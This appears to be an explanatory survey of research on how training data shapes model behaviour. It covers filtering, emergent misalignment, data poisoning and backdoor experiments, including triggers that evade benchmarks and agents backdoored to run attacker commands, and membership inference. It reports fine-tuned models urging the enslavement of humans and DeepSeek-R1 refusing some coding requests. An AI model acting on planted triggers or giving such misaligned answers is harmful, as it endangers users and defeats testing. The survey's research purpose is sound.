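Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured the effect of training on lawful but unsafe images, including images of violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. They trained the same image generator several times on about eight million images, changing only the share that a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe. They then requested 10,000 pictures from each version, 9,000 of them with prompts designed to produce unsafe images.

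| Unsafe images in training data | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The training data made no measurable difference for ordinary requests. It made some difference when people tried to get unsafe pictures, but removing every flagged image from the original dataset, which was 1.2% unsafe, still left about four-fifths of the unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues describe a 17-fold amplification, from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe output overall. That comparison means little, because nine-tenths of the prompts were adversarial and the output was still 16.6% unsafe when the model was trained on no flagged images.

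Missed images can't explain much of this remainder. Removing every image that any of four classifiers had flagged lowered the overall rate only from 16.6% to 13.6%. The researchers attribute the rest mainly to the model's ability to combine safe elements into unsafe pictures, which they inferred by ruling out other explanations. Nudity and sexual content increased most consistently with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. This may be because a model needs examples to draw a naked body but can make a humiliating scene out of ordinary people and objects.

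Later training also reduced the benefit of filtering. After fine-tuning on attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe, the unsafe share of the cleanest model's output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect the model had become better at drawing realistic pictures of all kinds.

### Dangerous knowledge

Filtering works best against specific facts, since a model is unlikely to infer an obscure laboratory finding from general text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They aimed to minimize what the models learned about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

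The simplest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list that another model had compiled from relevant scientific papers. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it labeled safe. Even this version increased training compute by less than 1%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of facts related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original benchmark, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side and is scored on which answer it gives the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either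 test.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Options not shown | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword filter and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models lost almost no general ability. On questions about the filtered material, they did no better than guessing when they couldn't see the answer options, but scored about ten points above chance on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, though some real knowledge may also have survived.

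The more important result is that filtering made the models harder to tamper with. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and previous researchers had typically undone safeguards added in post-training within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The main alternative, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes dangerous material. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

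O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that someone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They expect finding good data to be harder, since the WMDP benchmarks and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. The models were small, had no chat training, and answered only factual questions, so the results don't show how much filtering would hinder somebody planning an attack.

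The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, and they performed well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such an abstract itself. Circuit breaking helped to stop models from using supplied information, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

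O'Brien and colleagues also suggest why filtering works better for biology than for abuse. A dangerous fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge, and a model may even need some understanding of abuse to avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the 4chan results and the experiments with unsafe images. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also favours filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data, because post-training still lacks robust safeguards. It acknowledges, however, that filters struggle with information that has both harmful and legitimate uses.

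### Emergent misalignment

Some harmful output comes from data that contains no abuse, sexual images or dangerous facts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

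Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and also obtained it by training models on wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

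The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot between experiments. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly wrong medical, legal or security advice, and between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned. When they fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, the rate was below 0.5%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports rates above 40% for OLMo 3 7B, which had given aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. The researchers in both studies chose questions likely to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

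Training on insecure code has a less consistent effect than training on bad advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirms the original result for GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open-weight models tested showed it consistently, and both were very large (235 billion and 671 billion weights). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models became less aligned after training on insecure code.

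Wang and colleagues think this misalignment originates in pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the villain persona because a villain would give such advice, and the model then shows the villain's other behaviour too.

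Vetter and colleagues looked for the source of such features in the training data. The developers of their four models had not disclosed the pretraining corpora, so the team searched a million documents from a public corpus. The documents that most activated the features were often stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same material did. So the format of the examples or their machine-written style apparently matters, as well as their content.

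Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The less similar the question, the less harmful the answer after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They chose the layer of the network that predicted best, which probably makes the correlation look stronger than it is. Models they had only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern. Changing the format of the data, for example by presenting bad advice as code, roughly halved the effect on average.

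The two explanations conflict less than Li, Dai and colleagues suggest, because one is about what fine-tuning strengthens and the other is about where the effect will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. An outsider would need white-box access to the original model to make such a prediction, and would also need the fine-tuning data to use Li, Dai and colleagues' method.

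A few bad examples probably won't cause misalignment by accident. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, and 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed it. Those proportions are implausible in a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, but less so in a small post-training dataset written by one contractor or model.

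### How well would the corpus predict harmful output?

Outsiders who could read a model's pretraining corpus could predict what the model knows better than how it behaves. If the corpus contained no virology, the model probably couldn't explain virology unaided. But a lot of abuse in the corpus would be poor evidence that the finished assistant was abusive, because after preference training the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the one trained on clean text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered discussion of AI out of a pretraining corpus to test whether such discussion taught models to misbehave. In models that had also received extra text about well-behaved AI, the difference between filtered and unfiltered versions largely disappeared after post-training.

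However, post-training often hides an ability without removing it, as it does with memorised text. The pretraining corpus is therefore a better guide to what somebody could make a model do than to what it will say to an ordinary user. This matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw them after release.

The post-training data may be more informative about everyday behaviour, and can reveal problems that standard tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. The models appeared aligned on the usual questions, even when much of the mixture was insecure code. When the researchers added instructions that resembled a programming task, the models gave misaligned answers again, more often as the share of insecure code rose. A tester who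 had seen the data would have known to try a programming context, which the models' ordinary answers gave little reason to do.

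## How much planted data does it take to put a backdoor in a model?

The experiments with insecure code showed that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only in certain contexts, even when nobody chose those contexts. An attacker can aim for the same result by planting a backdoor through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how a model behaves.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) made a harmless backdoor. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, continue 105,000 lists of numbers. In 5,000 of the requests, the user gave the name Michael and the researchers also instructed the model to answer everything in German. The replies still contained only numbers, so none were in German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on all the lists. It answered 72% of general questions in German when they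 mentioned Michael, and none when they mentioned another name or no name. A model can pick up a habit from another copy's output even when the output looks unrelated to that habit, so someone reading the lists would have found nothing to remove.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A tester who never typed "Michael" would conclude that this model always answers in English. If the name appeared in one test question in a thousand, a thousand questions would produce fewer than one German answer on average, and the tester might dismiss a single German answer as a glitch.

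Attackers can also choose much rarer triggers. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form a trillion (10,000³) sequences, and no test covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, average performance over inputs that almost certainly don't include the trigger. A backdoor that works perfectly can therefore leave a model's benchmark scores unchanged.

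### How strangers can get text into a corpus

Most pretraining data comes from websites that the developer doesn't control. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that somebody could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M for $60 by buying expired domains that had hosted them. They also showed that a snapshot of Wikipedia can preserve a malicious edit even if volunteers revert it minutes later.

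Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern corpus, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a much wider opening, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters that Ai2 used for Dolma 3, a successor to the Dolma corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The planted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained it passed the filters:

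Share of crawled pages = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, about half the share exposed through comment sections. The estimate for comment sections could be too high because it ignores spam defences that don't show in a page's code. It also depends on one set of public filters, and companies may use stricter ones.

Post-training data is harder to reach because developers usually put it together privately. An attacker would probably need access to a contractor who writes examples or to a public dataset that the developer reuses.

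### The 250-document experiment

Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the corpus. If so, large models would be fairly safe, since an attacker would have to plant billions of tokens to control even 0.1% of a corpus of trillions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch.

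The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and each size trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with each combination, scattered at random through the corpus, and repeated every set-up three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

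The backdoor was only a nuisance. It was meant to make the model write gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, which is high for random text. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the average rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the backdoor failed at every size.

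The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so these documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, or about one token in 620,000.

| Model size (weights) | Training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
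| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell more than twentyfold between the smallest model and the largest, but the attack worked on both. The number of poisoned documents needed was only roughly constant and, if anything, was lower for the larger models. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, the 7- and 13-billion-weight models began producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model needed between 150 and 250.

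Part of the explanation may be that larger models generally learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the 5,000 "Michael" lists had no effect by themselves, and the model began answering in German only when the training data also included lists for other users.

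Souly and colleagues got similar results in other settings. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the new data. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The same pattern held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

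### What the number 250 does not settle

The backdoor in this experiment made models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. The result doesn't show that anyone who publishes 250 web pages can take over a chatbot. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws in code or bypass safety training, and that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in larger models. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

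When Souly and colleagues continued training the Pythia model on clean text, the German trigger gradually worked less often. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They didn't put their 72 pretrained models through post-training.

Getting the documents into the corpus may be the hardest part. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited by access rather than by the number of documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 crawled pages, most of which have no comment section, to get 250 poisoned ones into a corpus. They think automated commenting could do this. But their planted comments averaged 38 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish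 experiment.

Some developers also use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. A false statement in good English is therefore more likely to reach the model than the kind of gibberish document used in the 250-document attack.

### Do backdoors survive safety training?

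In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors could survive safety training, and that they survived more often in larger models. But they had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, which an outsider who can only post on the web could not do. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on clean data cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% in models of 3 to 30 billion weights.

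Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which was planted text, then gave each model clean post-training in three stages: example answers, preferred answers and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine.

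One trigger they tried was a rare string that an attacker would have to hide in something the agent reads, and the other was an ordinary-looking detail that could easily occur in a user's own request. The table gives results for the more effective of two kinds of planted text. It shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all the post-training.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary-looking trigger | Rare trigger |
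|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

As in the toxicity tests, the rates look high partly because they count the best of many attempts. A success rate of about 8% per attempt could be enough to give 92.7%. But an attacker may need only one success, and a popular agent will receive the same kind of request many times.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks.

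The planted text, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, came to 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 500,000 tokens, spread over 2,500 documents, with the rare trigger. The 4-billion-weight model then issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A similar amount of text had reliably produced gibberish in the other experiment. Here the behaviour was more complicated and the model had gone through post-training, but we can't tell from these two experiments which difference mattered more.

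Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They planted text, without a trigger, that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference for the favoured brand rose by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million weights) and their largest (1.3 billion). After clean post-training, 7.4 points of this increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

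The trigger may explain the disagreement. Ordinary conversations in the post-training data can shift a general preference, but they are unlikely to contain a trigger, so training on them would do little to remove the model's response to it. The two studies also used different planted text, post-training data and measures of success, any of which could explain the disagreement.

Developers therefore can't safely assume that post-training removes a backdoor, but it is too early to say how well one would survive in a commercial model. Hu and colleagues tested only fixed commands, not harmful code adapted to each project, and they left out the training stage on high-quality data that many developers add between pretraining and post-training. They consider checking an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. For example, a company can run an agent in an isolated environment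 and require a person to approve risky commands, which works whatever the trigger is.

### Planted medical misinformation

Poisoning can escape notice even without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. That share of the whole dataset would be about 3.8 million tokens. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but did as well as clean models on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models.

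This attack is easier to detect than a backdoor, at least in principle, because an ordinary question about the right subject could bring out the false claim. The benchmarks missed it because a model can do well on their questions and still make false medical statements elsewhere. Alber and colleagues proposed checking each answer against a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their method caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of warnings that are correct, was 85.7%. This implies that about one warning in five was a false alarm.

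The check doesn't require access to the training data, so a hospital could use it on a model whose developer hasn't disclosed that data. It works only where someone has already compiled reliable facts to compare with the model's answers, which is much easier to do for drug interactions than for politics or product recommendations.

### Has anyone poisoned a major model?

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of a deliberate backdoor in a major model's pretraining data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, though they had searched for one. They checked the image dataset CC3M for web addresses that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one, and its new owner was showing advertisements. A similar search of a few thousand addresses in LAION-400M found nothing malicious.

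This is modest evidence that such attacks were rare in the datasets the researchers examined. They could make the comparison because the list of addresses was public and, for CC3M, they had the original images. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can do the same for those companies' corpora. An attacker who planted a working backdoor would have good reason to leave it unused until it was valuable, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that nobody has tried.

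A planted falsehood that a chatbot repeats may not have come from its training data, because many chatbots search the web while answering and can pick it up from a manipulated page. Such a page may also contain hidden instructions to the model, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

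A company can block a bad web page immediately, but removing a falsehood that a model learned in training may require retraining. To find out whether a falsehood came from a web page or from training, an investigator can turn off the model's web access and ask again. If the model repeats the falsehood, it probably came from training, though whoever published it may have believed it and not meant to influence a model.

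### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The best-documented case of backdoor-like behaviour in a major model is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The security firm CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), published that November, reports that mentioning certain political topics made the model's code less secure. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) had recorded an earlier version of the finding in a database of AI incidents in September.

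CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of the instructions, and repeated every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The plain version told the model only that it was an assistant that generates code. Others added who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. These additions were irrelevant to the task. Another language model then rated how vulnerable each piece of code was, and a person who checked 85 of the ratings agreed with its judgement 91% of the time.

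With plain instructions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. This was not unusually high, since Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%.

That example is weaker evidence than it looks. Fifty tasks repeated five times give 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers. If the plain version also had 250 answers, the gap of about 8 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 7. CrowdStrike tried 120 additions, so a few gaps that large would probably appear by chance. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code with several related topics, including Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet, and that pattern is more persuasive.

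The model also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it planned the task in detail in its reasoning before declining. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to explain the insecure code, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to produce it. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate the topics with something negative, with worse code as a side effect, similar to emergent misalignment. The refusals suggest that DeepSeek did train the model on these topics, but they don't show that this training made its code worse.

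The size of the effect is also evidence against sabotage. A saboteur would presumably want the flaws to appear in far more than an extra 8% of answers, although some of the backdoors planted in experiments were just as weak. A more ordinary explanation is that unusual details in the instructions distract the model. CrowdStrike's tests included many harmless additions, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out for every topic.

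DeepSeek also made a smaller model by training a version of Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that it often had even stronger biases. If Llama didn't already have them, the smaller model probably learned them from those answers, which could happen without an outsider planting anything in a web crawl.

DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the test, but its training data is secret. With the post-training data, outsiders could check whether the examples that mention Tibet or Falun Gong contain refusals, hostile descriptions or bad code. They could then fine-tune a comparable model with and without those examples to see whether the examples cause the flaws in its code.

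## Can the weights show what a model was trained on?

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1's weights, but its training data has not been released. Researchers have tried two main ways of learning about a model's training data from the model itself. Membership inference tests statistically whether a given record was in the data. Reconstruction tries to recover the data, or at least its general make-up. Both methods produce some evidence, but neither comes close to producing a list of what the corpus contained.

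### Why weights are not a readable record

Each training document shifts a model's weights slightly, and the final weights are the total of those shifts. Many different corpora could lead to nearly the same weights, just as countless combinations of deposits and withdrawals could leave £500 in a bank account, and the balance doesn't show which one did.

A model is also far too small to store its training corpus. Ai2's OLMo 2 1B has about a billion weights, or roughly 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched about 9,000 gigabytes of the model's released training data for copies of certain documents. Compression can shrink text several times over, but not thousands of times.

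A fine-tuning dataset, however, may take up less than a gigabyte, which a large model can easily memorise, as Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*.

AI models can now read some things directly from weights, though not reliably. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Claude could do calculations on the weights but could not run the models. In all 15 runs, it correctly identified the component that continues repeated patterns, but it also answered that the training text was English. Kundu concludes that Claude recognised structure in the weights but relied on its expectations when asked about the data. In an earlier study of different networks, GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly six times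 out of six, so the failure may not be general, though even a correct answer identifies only the language of the corpus.

### How membership inference works

The tester takes a candidate record, such as a paragraph from a medical forum, and measures how well the model predicts it. The usual score is the loss, the average penalty per token. A low loss alone is weak evidence that the model trained on the record, because a model predicts a cliché well whether or not it trained on that particular copy.

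The tester therefore compares the score with those of reference models, which are similar models with known training data. In one of the strongest methods, the likelihood ratio attack, the tester trains many reference models on random halves of a large pool of text, so that about half of them have trained on any given record. These models show what scores to expect with and without the record:

Λ = P(score, if the model trained on the record) ÷ P(score, if it did not)

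Suppose reference models trained on the paragraph have losses around 2.0, and the others around 2.1. If the target model's loss is 1.98, Λ is above 1, which is evidence that it trained on the paragraph too. The tester sets a threshold and flags every record whose Λ exceeds it.

Members are records that were in the training data. The test's true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a record lowers both rates.

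These rates don't directly give the chance that a flagged record is a member, which also depends on how common members are among the candidates. Take a test with a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%, and apply it to 100,000 candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member, the test flags 30 of the 100 members and 999 of the 99,900 non-members:

Chance that a flagged record is a member = 30 ÷ (30 + 999) ≈ 3%

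If half the candidates are members, the test flags 15,000 members and 500 non-members, and the chance that a flagged candidate is a member rises to 97%. When a model's training data is undisclosed, the tester usually doesn't know what share of the candidates are members.

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

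### How the tests perform on language models

Several early studies reported AUCs of about 0.8. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues explain in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) that those studies took their members from before the model's training cut-off and their non-members from after it, so the two groups also differed in topics and wording. In 2024 Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could beat the reported attacks without using the model. The same year, Michael Duan and colleagues compared members and non-members from the same sources and found that the attacks often did no better than guessing.

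Those attacks had mostly skipped the reference models, because training even one large model is expensive. Hayes and colleagues tested whether this shortcut explained the poor results. They trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and one billion weights, and used 128 reference models in each attack. With one pass through a corpus of the standard size, as is common in large training runs, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Ten passes through the same text raised the AUC to 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights.

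Even among the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be members, 287 were not. A record in this top group was about 2.5 times as likely to come from the training data as from outside it, but half of the candidates in that experiment were members. If only one candidate in 1,000 had been a member, about one in 400 records in the top group would have come from the training data.

Banaei and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled test so far. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, chose one document from each pair at random, and repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents inserted. Ai2's original run used the same data in the same order, apart from the substitutions, so it shows what the model would have been like without the inserted documents. The table covers 4,832 pairs in which the model trained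 on the inserted document only once. The last column gives the number of pairs a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a developer had used a whole collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of several scores) | 0.566 | Not reported |
| The published model from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Ai2's run on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
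| Ai2's run on the original data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the best reference, the test caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined score raised this to 8.8%. The test did much better on some records, catching 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange with a threshold set specifically for them. It caught about 6% of scientific papers inserted once and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the last figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Post-training did little to hide the effect, leaving 89% of the average difference.

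Collections are easier to detect because the differences between individual documents average out. Inserting a document raised its average log-probability per token by 0.0221 relative to its partner, and this difference had a standard deviation of 0.0309 across pairs. For the error rates used in the table, the standard formula gives

Pairs needed ≈ (2.49 × 0.0309 ÷ 0.0221)² ≈ 12

which is close to the 13 that Banaei and colleagues report. A newspaper with thousands of articles could gather that much evidence, but somebody worried about one forum post could not.

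The newspaper would also need comparable articles that the developer could not have used, such as unpublished drafts. Inserting scientific papers into the training data also made other papers from the same archive easier to predict, and this side effect was almost twice as large as the effect of inserting the paper being tested. When the team compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 papers it had never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

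The two best references in the table are models trained on almost the same data as the target. If that data is secret, outsiders can't train such a model, so they have to use a weaker reference or none.

Methods for detecting training data may still improve. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes an attack that uses reinforcement learning to detect and reconstruct training data. The attack consistently beat passive tests, which only measure how well the model predicts a record. This suggests that weights hold more information about training data than passive tests detect.

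### Can a test prove that a developer used someone's data?

Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that membership inference can't prove a model was trained on a particular work. To convince a court, a writer would have to show that the test rarely flags a model that did not train on the writer's work. Measuring that false positive rate requires versions of the model trained without the work. Nobody outside the company can make those versions, because the rest of the data is secret and retraining a large model costs too much. Testing the model on texts it didn't train on doesn't solve the problem, since those texts may also differ from the writer's work in other ways.

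Banaei and colleagues' experiment supports this argument. They could measure the error rate because Ai2 had published the data, its order and a training run without the added documents. Zingg and colleagues likewise note that proving a developer used sensitive data is harder when the corpus is closed.

Zhang and colleagues allowed two exceptions. One is extraction, where the model reproduces enough of a text that coincidence is not a credible explanation. The other is a canary, a random string that the owner plants in a document before publishing it. Suppose the owner picks one string at random from 1,000 similar ones and keeps the other 999 secret. If the developer never used the document, each string is equally likely to be the one the model predicts best, so the planted string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The owner therefore knows the false positive rate without retraining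 anything. A canary works only if the owner planted it before the developer collected the text and the model retained some trace of it.

Copying on the web also makes membership in the corpus less clear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the corpus may overlap heavily with text inside it, and that a lightly reworded copy can preserve sensitive information without matching the original. A test could correctly find that a blog post was not in the corpus even though the model had learned the same facts from another site.

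### Reconstructing training data from weights

Researchers have reconstructed training images from the weights of image networks. Morris and colleagues explain that those methods adjust the input gradually, which is impossible with text because it consists of separate tokens. Their own method therefore selects existing text from a public collection instead of generating it.

It requires the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning. For each public text *x*, the software calculates *g*(*x*), the direction in which training on that text would shift the original weights. It then looks for a set of texts whose combined shift points towards the fine-tuned weights, by making this sum as large as possible:

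Sum of *g*(*x*) · (*θ*_final − *θ*_base)

Here *θ*_base and *θ*_final are the weights before and after fine-tuning. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model sorted news articles into four categories. The method selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages, which were labelled with the fine-tuned model's answers. A new model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for randomly selected passages and 88% for the real training data.

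The selected passages were useful substitutes for the original articles, but not the articles themselves. On a measure of distance between two sets of text, they were 1.07 from the real data, compared with 1.11 for random passages and about 0.69 for genuine training examples. The method came closer to the real data when the public collection already contained some of it, so it may be more useful to someone who suspects a particular dataset than to someone who has none in mind.

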